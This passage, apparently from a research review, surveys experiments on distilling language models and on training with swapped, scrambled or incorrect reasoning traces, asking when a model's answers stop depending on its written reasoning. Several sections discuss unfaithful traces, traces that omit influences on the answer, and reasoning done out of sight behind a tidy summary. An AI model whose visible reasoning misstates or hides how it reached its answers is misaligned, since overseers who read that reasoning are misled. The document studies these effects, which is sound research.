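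One reason to expect harm is that the student trains on the teacher's text but later has to continue its own. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but they come in positions that a novice rarely reaches. If the teacher never writes "23 × 4 = 82", its text contains no example of noticing and correcting that error, so one mistake by the student tends to lead to others.

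The student also has to reason in another model's style. Models differ in how they divide up a problem, how often they check their work and when they abandon an approach. A student can copy a teacher's phrases and layout without being able to solve problems the way the teacher does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small students can learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's elaborate traces.

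### On-policy distillation and the two directions of KL

On-policy distillation addresses the first problem because the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only target probabilities for each token. In the chess analogy, a coach marks every move of the novice's own games, whereas with reinforcement learning the novice finds out only who won.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write both kinds of distillation as one objective:

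$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a text of *L* tokens, and *π*<sub>S</sub> and *π*<sub>T</sub> are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token. The letter *ρ* stands for whichever model writes the text. If the teacher writes it, the distillation is off-policy, and if the student does, it is on-policy. *D* measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, usually by the KL divergence, which can run in either direction:

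$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v \pi_T(v) \ln \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v \pi_S(v) \ln \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Suppose the teacher starts the ticket problem with the tickets half the time and with the booking fee the other half, while the student starts with the tickets 98 percent of the time. The forward KL divergence is 1.27 nats and the reverse is 0.60. If we swap the two models' probabilities, the figures swap too. Forward KL therefore penalizes a student more for rarely doing something the teacher often does, and reverse KL penalizes it more for often doing something the teacher rarely does.

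SFT on a teacher's text is a sampled version of forward KL, while on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds its theory around that pairing. But the choice of which model generates the training text doesn't determine the direction of the KL, and if a comparison changes both, we can't tell which one mattered.

On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The Qwen team reports that a model already trained on a teacher's text scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised that model's score to 67.6 percent using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4 percent using 1,800. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5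 all use on-policy distillation in post-training.

In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong turns but not the wrong answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. A teacher that scores tokens this way trains the student to give the answer its trace implies, even when the trace is mistaken. If anything, this should make the student's answers depend more on its trace.

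In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the student model with extra information in its prompt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called SDPO. In their example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*, the model writes one, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The same model then rereads its original attempt with the feedback in view, and its probabilities fall on the tokens that caused the mistake. For each possible token *v*, the training signal is

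$$A(v) = \ln \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<n})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<n})}$$

where *f* is the feedback. A positive value makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, instead gives every token in an attempt the same signal: the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the whole group of attempts at the same problem. On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8 percent accuracy and GRPO 41.2 percent. (The self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used against hallucination gave the teacher no extra information.)

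### Learning to chat and forgetting how to do mathematics

In 2026, researchers investigated why SFT on another model's outputs often makes a student less capable. They trained several students on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests, then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests. The students mostly scored about as well as before on instruction following and on MMLU, where the answer is a single token. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems, which usually need long reasoning, and the losses were larger on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference.

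The researchers considered four explanations. Qwen students got worse even after training on text from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so imitation of less capable models can't be the whole explanation. There was also little support for the idea that students get worse because they are trying to fit surprising text. A student's average surprise at the teacher's text only weakly predicted the damage, and training on lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than training on chat answers, although the lists were more surprising.

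They also tested whether the training had acted like random noise in the weights. They trained the student on a mix of its own answers and the teacher's, with each answer labelled by its source. The trained student was worse at mathematics only when the prompt carried the teacher's label. Random noise would have made it worse under both labels.

The remaining explanation was style. The researchers concluded that the student had adopted a way of reasoning that it was bad at using. For example, Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics with headings and formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on text from a small Llama model. A little training on chat answers that the student had written before the experiment, which were unrelated to the tests, usually restored most of its mathematical ability. Starting its solution with a few words that the student had written before the training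 also helped. Students that could reason in a separate trace lost less when the training covered only their final answers.

The quick recovery is good evidence that the skills were still there, since chat answers could hardly have taught olympiad mathematics from scratch. It's weaker evidence that style caused the impairment, because training a model on its old outputs makes it more like its old self in every respect, not just style. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student also remained partly impaired when the researchers updated all of its weights instead of a small add-on.

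### Wrong traces, paraphrased traces and the words in between

If an unfamiliar style can hurt training this much, a flawed trace in a familiar style might be better training data than a perfect one in an unfamiliar style. To test this, Chandra and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on the correct solutions, on the wrong ones, or on correct solutions written by people.

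The 2-billion-parameter Gemma student scored higher after training on wrong model-written solutions than after training on human ones. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, it scored 29 percent with human solutions, 40 percent with wrong model-written ones and 38 percent with correct model-written ones. On the harder MATH test, the scores were 17, 19 and 23 percent, respectively. Training on the larger model's paraphrases of the human solutions also raised MATH scores, from 17 to 20 percent for the small student and from 30 to 37 percent for a 9-billion-parameter student.

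Part of the explanation is that the label "wrong" describes only a solution's final answer. In a sample of ten wrong solutions from the Gemma model, six had only minor problems, while four of ten "correct" ones were fundamentally flawed. One of those four reached the right total in a counting problem by counting some cases twice.

Chandra and colleagues argue that closeness to the student's own text explains much of the rest. The small student's loss at the start of training was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.57 on model-written ones. But closeness isn't enough. They had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. The student's starting loss on these was 0.59, about the same as on the good ones, yet a student trained only on them scored 8 percent. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, students trained on correct traces also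 did about twice as well as those trained on wrong ones.

It also isn't clear that paraphrasing worked by bringing the text closer. It reduced the average surprise from 1.39 to 1.35 nats per token, a tiny change to explain a gain of several points. The paraphrases may have helped in a way that average surprise doesn't measure, which would fit the experiments with chat answers.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tried to separate a trace's style from its content. The student was Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, and the teacher was gpt-oss-120b. In their method, the two models take turns. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see" and "wait", the teacher writes the code, numbers and ideas, and small classifiers determine where each should stop. The scores below are percentages on two programming tests.

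| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| Student's own solutions, best of five | 54.6 | 18.3 |
| Teacher's reasoning and answer | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's answer | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| Student and teacher taking turns | 62.9 | 25.4 |

The teacher clearly had something to teach, but the student couldn't learn it from the teacher's unedited text. Training the student on its own solutions didn't improve its results on these two tests, though it did them little harm.

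Huang and colleagues class words like "wait" and "but" as irrelevant to the task, which is probably wrong. A model that never writes "wait" may also stop going back to check its work. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models each trained on 800 of their own correct traces, which they had written under an instruction not to express doubt. One model's AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent, and the other's fell from 16.7 to 3.3 percent. The test has only thirty problems, so the first model went from four solved to two and the second from five to one, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

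By contrast, in the study of chat answers, students lost little mathematical ability when they trained on their own answers written in a pirate's voice. The prompt changed the style in both experiments, but writing in a pirate's voice doesn't stop a model from checking its work.

### Imitating the format

Some researchers think SFT on reasoning mostly teaches a model what reasoning looks like. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 37.8 to 64.0 percent. The average was 62.6 percent after training on ten solutions with wrong answers, 52.4 percent with shuffled steps, and 51.6 percent with garbled text. Training on about 250 times as much data brought no further gain.

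Ten examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so it must have known most of it already. Yang and colleagues infer that the gain came from imitating a format and not from better reasoning. But when they trained the model on ten answers without steps, its average score fell to 8.3 percent. If the written steps hadn't helped the model reach its answers, removing them should have made little difference. It seems more likely that the examples got the model to write out steps it needed. The effect also depended heavily on the student model. Two weaker models barely improved, and the largest one already did as well without the examples.

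*The Imitation Game* (2026) supports the format account with different tests. SFT raised the score on ARC-Challenge, where knowing the answer format helps, by 5.5 percent. On the main target task, SFT gained only 3.3 percent before levelling off, while GRPO gained 9.8 percent.

A result like this may partly reflect stopping training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on long mathematical traces from Qwen3-32B and tracked their scores in other subjects. After one pass through the data, the gains outside mathematics were small and some scores had fallen. After eight passes, many of the scores had recovered and risen well above where they began. Qwen3-14B-Base went from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on programming. The trained models' own traces were longest when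 performance was worst and became shorter as it recovered.

Ren and colleagues also trained this model only on traces from the Countdown game, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7 to 41.7 percent. The game involves little mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model probably learned habits such as checking and backtracking. Weaker students trained on long traces tended to imitate their length without much benefit.

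These students were pretrained but not instruction-tuned, whereas Huang and colleagues started with a finished reasoning model. That may explain much of the disagreement. Unlike a base model, a finished model has already been trained to reason in its own style and can lose something by changing it.

### Changing only who writes the text

Most comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning change the source of the text, the loss and the size of the updates all at once. Piskorz and colleagues at the University of Cambridge varied these separately. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter Llama students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They did three runs of every combination of text source, KL direction and learning rate, using two learning rates to vary the size of the updates.

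Accuracy depended little on whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. The best average across the three tasks was 72 percent with student-written text and 73 percent with teacher-written text. Forward KL gave between 71 and 73 percent in every combination, but reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 percent.

Forward KL adjusts a token's score in proportion to the difference between the two models' probabilities, so it can teach the student something it would never have written. The adjustment from reverse KL also scales with the student's own probability, so it nearly vanishes for tokens the student never uses. It can become very large when the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none. Reverse KL therefore works best on the student's own text, where it can correct what the student tends to write.

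Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. The average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times as high. This seriously challenges the claim that on-policy training protects a model's earlier skills. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting increases with how far training moves a model, and a high learning rate can move a model far regardless of who wrote the training text.

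Thinking Machines Lab found a similar effect with SFT on Qwen3-32B's own unfiltered samples. This training should in principle leave the model unchanged, but at any practical learning rate it made the model worse at following instructions. The lab attributes this to each small batch differing by chance from the model's true distribution. Training on these batches shifts the model slightly, and the fixed samples then no longer quite match its distribution.

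In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) prove that self-distillation can retain earlier tasks that SFT overwrites. They treat reasoning as a path through a graph. SFT on a complete path changes the model's choice at every point along it, but self-distillation with a hint about the key transitions changes the model's choices only at those transitions. The result depends heavily on the assumption that tasks conflict only at the routine steps, which self-distillation leaves unchanged. In the Cambridge experiments, where the teacher supplied no such hints, training on the teacher's text changed no more of the weights than training on the student's.

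On-policy text, which the student writes itself, did help in some cases. Students that had learned Countdown with three numbers did better on the harder four-number version if they had written their own training text, but the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. In a single run on mathematics with longer solutions, the student's own text with reverse KL also gave the best result.

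The Cambridge results show that training on another model's text need not be harmful, but not that a fully trained reasoning model can safely learn from thousands of tokens of an unrelated model's reasoning. The teachers' responses in the main experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, and compounding errors should matter more in longer traces. Each teacher also came from the student's own model family, which probably limited the difference in style.

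In a small experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. The students switched almost entirely to Spanish under three of the four combinations of text source and KL direction. In the fourth, where students learned from their own text with reverse KL, they mostly stayed in English. If a teacher regularly leaves certain influences out of its traces, students might pick up that tendency in the same way.

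### When the student is its own teacher

Self-distillation keeps the student's own text and needs no outside model, but the teacher has information that the student will lack in use, which changes how the teacher reasons. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a model with a full solution in view used words such as "wait" and "maybe" far less often. When they used SDPO to train a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 towards such a teacher, the student also expressed doubt less often, and its AIME 2024 performance fell by about 40 percent. GRPO raised the same model's score slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. Showing the teacher only the solution's final write-up, without the reasoning before it, reduced the damage.

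*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that SDPO can also work well on mathematics. With a fixed teacher, it raised an AIME score from 32.7 to 56.4 percent, compared with 44.7 for GRPO. But after further training on science, tool use and programming, the mathematics score fell to 34.4 percent and tool use ended at 9.9. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. When the teacher closely followed the student's updates, the model collapsed during the third task, probably because errors passed back and forth between teacher and student.

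The study's standard version of SDPO corrected only the text after the reasoning trace. Correcting the trace as well helped with tool use, where traces are short, but hurt performance in mathematics and science.

### Reasoning badly and reasoning unfaithfully

Accuracy scores don't distinguish bad reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. If a student makes a mistake in the ticket problem and gives the wrong total that follows from it, its reasoning is faithful but its answer is marked wrong. If it makes the same mistake and still answers 100, the answer is marked correct even though it didn't come from the trace.

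A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture, and may count against it, because a student that had learned to write plausible steps while computing its answers some other way shouldn't lose much accuracy when its steps get worse. The students trained on chat answers lost the most accuracy on tasks that required the most writing, and recovered after a little training on their own text. That looks like a shallow mismatch between a model and the style it was trained to copy. The researchers didn't test whether the answers followed from the traces, so the results aren't yet evidence of unfaithfulness.

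Editing the traces would help distinguish a mismatch from decoupling. If the problem is only a mismatch, the student's answers should change with its steps about as often as they did before training, and its wrong answers should mostly follow from its wrong steps. If the problem is decoupling, edits should change its answers less often than they change those of a student trained on its own traces. The two students would need to be equally accurate without a trace, since a student that can answer directly needs its trace less. A planted cue that changed both students' answers equally often, but that the student trained on borrowed text mentioned less, would suggest reduced disclosure. If that difference remained after a little training on the student's own text restored its accuracy, style alone couldn't explain it.

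This test matters more for two of the training methods above than for ordinary distillation. Huang and colleagues trained one student on its own reasoning followed by the teacher's answer. Whenever that answer contradicted the reasoning, the example trained the student to give an answer its own trace didn't support. SDPO, as Wang and colleagues used it, could have the same effect, because it trains the answer towards a teacher that has seen a solution and leaves the trace uncorrected. The student writes its own trace in both cases, so if its answers stopped depending on its reasoning, training on another model's reasoning couldn't be the cause.

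## Controlled experiments that damage or swap the training traces

Traces from two teachers differ in style and length as well as in how well they lead to their answers, so ordinary distillation can't show which difference matters. Some researchers have instead kept each problem and its correct answer and damaged only the trace between them. If a student trained on damaged traces answers as accurately as one trained on intact traces, its accuracy can't have depended on whatever the damage destroyed.

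### A word problem that a program can check

The most thorough experiment of this kind uses iGSM, a synthetic collection of grade-school word problems. A program generates each problem, so another program can check every step of a solution. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, illustrate it with a problem that amounts to this:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
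- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so every number lies between 0 and 22. The correct trace defines one quantity per step:

$$w = 18, \quad A = 3 + w = 21, \quad Q = A = 21, \quad m = Q + w = 39 \to 16, \quad z = A \times m = 336 \to 14$$

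Here *w* is the number of ilea in a manatee, *A* the manatees in a marsh, *Q* the salivary glands in a manatee, *m* the organs in a manatee and *z* the organs in a marsh. The walruses are irrelevant. The values of *m* and *z* aren't in the problem, so the solver has to work out that a manatee's organs are its salivary glands plus its ilea.

The checker requires that every symbol has a definition before its first use, that each step uses exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. Writing "21 × 16 = 15" fails on arithmetic. Writing *m* = *A* + *w* also fails, even though *A* and *Q* are both 21 and the result is the same, because the number of organs in a manatee depends on its glands and not on how many manatees share its marsh. A trace that passes is valid. (The checker ignores which operation combines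 the inputs, so a few traces pass and still lead to wrong answers.)

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations (the manatee problem has five) and tested them on problems with up to 23. The models differed only in their training traces. One learned from correct, or "clean", traces, another from swapped traces, each taken from an unrelated problem, and a third learned to give the answer with no trace.

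The rest learned from partly scrambled traces. The researchers took the first 10, 30, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a trace's sentences, shuffled all their tokens together into a single block, and left any later sentences intact. Because they scrambled whole sentences, the "10 percent" setting scrambled 21 percent of the tokens on average, and the "30 percent" setting scrambled 29 percent.

### Swapped and scrambled traces

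The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of operations. A model that always answers 0 scores about 15 percent, so scores close to that are no better than guessing.

| Training traces | 4 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% scrambled | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% scrambled | 100 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
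| 50% scrambled | 98.6 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped | 100 | 66.4 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 100 | 84.6 | 58.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the correct answer, 11. Across the training range, it got 82 percent of problems right, compared with 88 percent for the model with no trace. Most of the problems in that range are short, and a model can solve short problems without writing anything down. Beyond the training range, the swapped-trace model was guessing.

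The swapped traces therefore did not measurably help, and probably did some harm. Much of the training went into predicting text unrelated to the answer, which may be why this model did worse than the one that wrote no trace. This is a clear case of a model writing fluent steps and getting its answer some other way.

Scrambling 10 percent of the sentences did not lower accuracy, even on the hardest problems. The scrambled model's small lead at 23 operations is not meaningful, because two runs of the clean model differed by ten points there. The order of the steps probably explains much of this result. Each quantity comes after everything it depends on, so the first sentence of a trace must define a quantity that depends on no others, and the model can find its value in the problem. Scrambling 30 percent also affects later steps, and accuracy at 20 operations falls by about half.

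Even the heavily scrambled text helped. At 15 operations, the 30 percent model scored 75 percent, compared with 25 percent for the model with no trace. In one of its solutions, the readable steps used two correct values, 13 and 22, that the model had worked out only inside the scrambled block. In another, it took a 5 from the block where it needed a 19. Every later calculation was right, but the wrong value led to a wrong answer.

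Two examples can't prove much, but the answers in them seem to come from what the model wrote, even though the checker rejects the traces and a person couldn't read the first part of them. The swapped traces are equally invalid, but the answers that follow them have nothing to do with them. A test of validity alone would miss this difference because it would give both models a score of zero.

### Invalid traces after clean training

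The model trained on clean traces also wrote many invalid ones on problems longer than those in its training data. Of its correct answers, 0.5 percent had an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5 percent at 20 and 31.6 percent at 23. Training for twice as long made little difference.

This looks like a model whose answers are gradually coming loose from its steps, but the counts behind the figures suggest something else. The share depends on how often traces are invalid and on how often an answer survives an invalid trace:

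$$P(\text{invalid} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{P(\text{invalid}) \; P(\text{right} \mid \text{invalid})}{P(\text{right})}$$

The share of right answers that followed an invalid trace was 7.5 percent at 20 operations (0.198 × 0.316 / 0.833) and 31.6 percent at 23 operations (0.576 × 0.318 / 0.580). This share rose because the model wrote almost three times as many invalid traces on the harder problems and got fewer answers right overall. The chance of a right answer after an invalid trace stayed at about 32 percent. After a valid trace at 23 operations, the model was right 94 percent of the time. Part of that difference may arise because some problems are harder for both steps and answers, but a model that was bypassing its traces shouldn't show such a large one.

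Many of the errors also didn't change the final answer. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 377 of these, the trace was well formed but a step used the wrong input. In 353 of the 377, either the wrong input produced the right value anyway, as in the example of *A* and *Q*, or a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. A reader who followed such a trace line by line would arrive at the model's answer. Another 352 traces didn't parse, for example because they used an undefined symbol, and it's harder to say what happened in those.

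Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure faithfulness. Their result suggests that a correct answer is poor evidence of a correct derivation, especially on unfamiliar problems. In about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, a reader could find an error only by going back to the problem.

A second set of experiments is more relevant to disclosure. The original iGSM training traces compute only the necessary quantities, and models trained on them do the same, which earlier researchers took as evidence of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues instead trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, the model also computed unnecessary ones, an average of 2.5 per trace at 15 operations.

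Another test kept the problem text but changed the question. If the manatee problem asks only for a manatee's salivary glands, the model doesn't need to compute the organs in the marsh. The clean model sometimes computed them anyway, though it almost never computed the walruses. On problems with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps from 0.4 to 3.7 percent. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3 to 9.6 percent. The model had partly learned which quantities usually appear in a trace, rather than which ones the question requires. The students that copied their teacher's Spanish also picked up a habit from their training traces, and models could learn habits of disclosure the same way.

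### Mazes and reading comprehension

The idea of swapping traces came from research on mazes. Valmeekam trained models on the records of a search algorithm, which list each square as the algorithm considers it, followed by the path it found. In one experiment, pretrained models learned from 50,000 mazes, each paired with the record from a different maze. They found a correct path in 98 percent of new mazes of the same kind but never produced a valid record. Models trained on the right records found a correct path in 100 percent. On three of the four other kinds of maze, the swapped-trace models did clearly worse than the models trained on the right records, scoring 77 percent against 99 on one kind.

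Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that accuracy was high when all the maze records were correct or all were swapped, and dipped when the training data mixed the two. They suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than meaning. In other words, a model can learn to use its traces if they're always relevant and to ignore them if they never are, but neither approach works reliably with a mixture. They also found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of swapped-trace models while the traces stayed almost entirely invalid. The traces didn't improve because the training selected only for correct answers.

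*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) extends the experiment to ordinary language. A typical question lists ten facts about a man's career and asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University. The correct trace names the relation between the two jobs ("during") and quotes the fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect version, the researchers substituted a wrong relation and a wrong fact but kept the right answer.

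The experiments used three datasets. CoTemp QA has questions about overlapping events, MARCO has real search queries with long passages, and bAbI has simple reading comprehension exercises. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

| Dataset | Student | Trained on answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
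| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

On CoTemp QA, the two smaller students did best after training on incorrect traces. One of them labelled the relation in the museum question "overlap", quoted a fact about a Royal Air Force college, and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". The answer contradicts the trace, as in the training data.

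The answers-only column matters most for interpreting these results. Training on correct traces clearly beat training on answers alone only for Qwen on MARCO, where the answers-only score is so low that it may reflect a problem unrelated to reasoning. In the other rows, the students had little need for a trace because the answer was usually in the passage and they could learn to find it directly.

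The incorrect traces weren't entirely uninformative either. On CoTemp QA, the two smaller students trained on wrong facts still quoted the right fact 57 and 74 percent of the time. Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether right traces and right answers went together in these students. They got χ² values of 0.34 and 2.93, below the significance threshold of 3.84, and concluded that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to detect a relationship doesn't show there is none, and the second value isn't far below the threshold.

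### Right answers before right steps

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* followed models during training, whereas the experiments above examined them afterward. It used clean traces throughout, and its models were about the size of those in the iGSM study. They were trained on facts about 1,000 invented entities and on questions that combined those facts, such as which of three people is tallest. For that question, the trace lists the heights before the answer names the tallest person. The researchers tested the models on people whose heights were in the training data but who had never appeared in a comparison.

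They tracked the difference between two accuracies over the course of training:

$$G(t) = \text{Acc}_{\text{answer}}(t) - \text{Acc}_{\text{answer and trace}}(t)$$

*G* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly after a wrong trace. It began near zero, when the model could produce neither correct answers nor correct traces, rose to a peak, and then shrank as correct answers increasingly came with correct traces. When the questions involved more people, *G* peaked higher and took longer to shrink.

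The researchers interpret this as a temporary phase in which the model finds a shortcut before it learns the procedure. Lucky guesses could explain some of the gap, since a random choice among three names is right a third of the time, but they don't explain why the gap grew with more names. In the sorting task, the scoring exaggerates the gap because a partly correct order earned partial credit as an answer but none in the combined measure.

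If the pattern holds for larger models, a student trained only briefly on borrowed traces might write worse steps than its accuracy suggests, and more training on the same traces might fix the problem. This would resemble the dip and recovery in accuracy that Ren and colleagues saw outside mathematics. But *G* measures validity, so it could close because the traces became correct even if the model kept its shortcut.

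In one task, the model had to list the entities that met each of several conditions and then name the only one on every list. With two conditions, it wrote the right lists 93 percent of the time but gave the right answer 1 percent of the time. It had learned to write correct steps without learning to use them to find the answer.

### How problem difficulty changes reliance on the trace

All of these models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers (12 in the iGSM and *Kinetics* models). This limits how many calculations a model can do in sequence before it writes down a result, so a trace is most useful for long chains in which each step depends on the one before. Puduppully and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which meaningless filler tokens could replace reasoning on a problem whose parts can be solved in parallel, but didn't seem to replace step-by-step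 reasoning.

The no-trace row of the iGSM table shows this limit. Without a trace, the model solves every four-operation problem and 58 percent of those with ten operations, but does barely better than guessing at 20. The clean model's lead over it grows from zero at four operations to 65 points at 20. This lead is a rough measure of how much the trace contributes. Difficulty may also explain why swapped traces did so much better in mazes than in iGSM. The unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on the same grid, whereas the unfamiliar iGSM problems required longer calculations.

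*The Kinetics of Reasoning* gives more direct evidence from inside the models. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of relations, for example from a person to an employer to a city. Models trained only on answers failed completely on held-out entities, while those trained with traces succeeded every time. Causal tracing, which identifies the internal activations critical to an answer, showed a strong step-by-step dependence running through the model on this task. It showed no clear pattern on comparison questions, which a model can answer well without a trace.

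As problems get harder, therefore, answers tend to depend more on the trace, while the trace tends to become less valid. In the iGSM results, the share of invalid traces rose from about 1 percent at 15 operations to 58 percent at 23, even though by then the model could not reach an answer without the trace. Measuring faithfulness by validity would make the model look least faithful on the problems where it depended most on its trace.

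These results support the rival account's point that a student without a shortcut has to rely on its trace. Decoupling is easier to learn on problems the student can already answer directly, where it can learn to reproduce the trace without using it. A developer who rewrites the reasoning for easy questions could therefore teach decoupling without a drop in accuracy that would reveal the problem. A student that had learned to ignore its trace would start failing on hard questions.

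In the swapped and incorrect datasets, the trace didn't lead to the answer, so the student's best policy was to ignore it. Most rewritten reasoning does lead to the answer, and the student can lower its loss by using it. The experiments therefore show that imitation can produce decoupling when the trace doesn't help predict the answer, but not that imitation usually does so.

### From crude damage to realistic rewriting

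Experiments with larger models and more realistic traces give less extreme results. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) started with 4,618 correct long traces and deleted steps, reordered them or inserted steps from other problems. All three changes hurt the student far more than altering the content within steps. This suggests that the student learns more than what reasoning looks like, since a shuffled trace has all the same phrases. The order in which steps build on each other seems to matter more than whether each step is true.

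*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) also found that errors of content matter less. It compared training on correct and incorrect long traces under two training objectives and found that correctness wasn't the main bottleneck. Chandra and colleagues found much the same with wrong solutions in a familiar style.

Cutting traces short can be worse than removing them. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate websites by imitating Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote reasoning before each click or keystroke. They kept the actions the same and varied the reasoning. The scores are success rates on 381 tasks.

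| Reasoning in the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |
| Student before training | 31.0% |

The difference between no reasoning and 500 characters is about ten tasks and could be chance. The drop to 26.8 percent is more convincing, and it left the student worse than before training. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought. Cutting the reasoning short also removes the end, where a decision would normally appear, so the student trains on actions paired with reasoning that hasn't yet reached them. That could weaken the link between reasoning and action, but Lù and Reddy measured only task success.

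Another of their results is closer to real rewriting. When Gemini had a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning did not get longer, and the student trained on it scored only 24.4 percent. Lù and Reddy hypothesize that Gemini did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote something more like a summary. If so, the student learned from a tidy account that left out much of the computation. The two sets of training data also contained different attempts at the tasks, so the style of reasoning may not fully explain the result.

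Bhambri and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite DeepSeek-R1's traces for CoTemp QA as summaries or as after-the-fact explanations. All but one of the student models were most accurate after training on the original traces, even though the 100 people who rated the traces, 25 for each type, found the originals the hardest to follow. They did not test whether rewriting also changed how much the models' answers depended on their reasoning.

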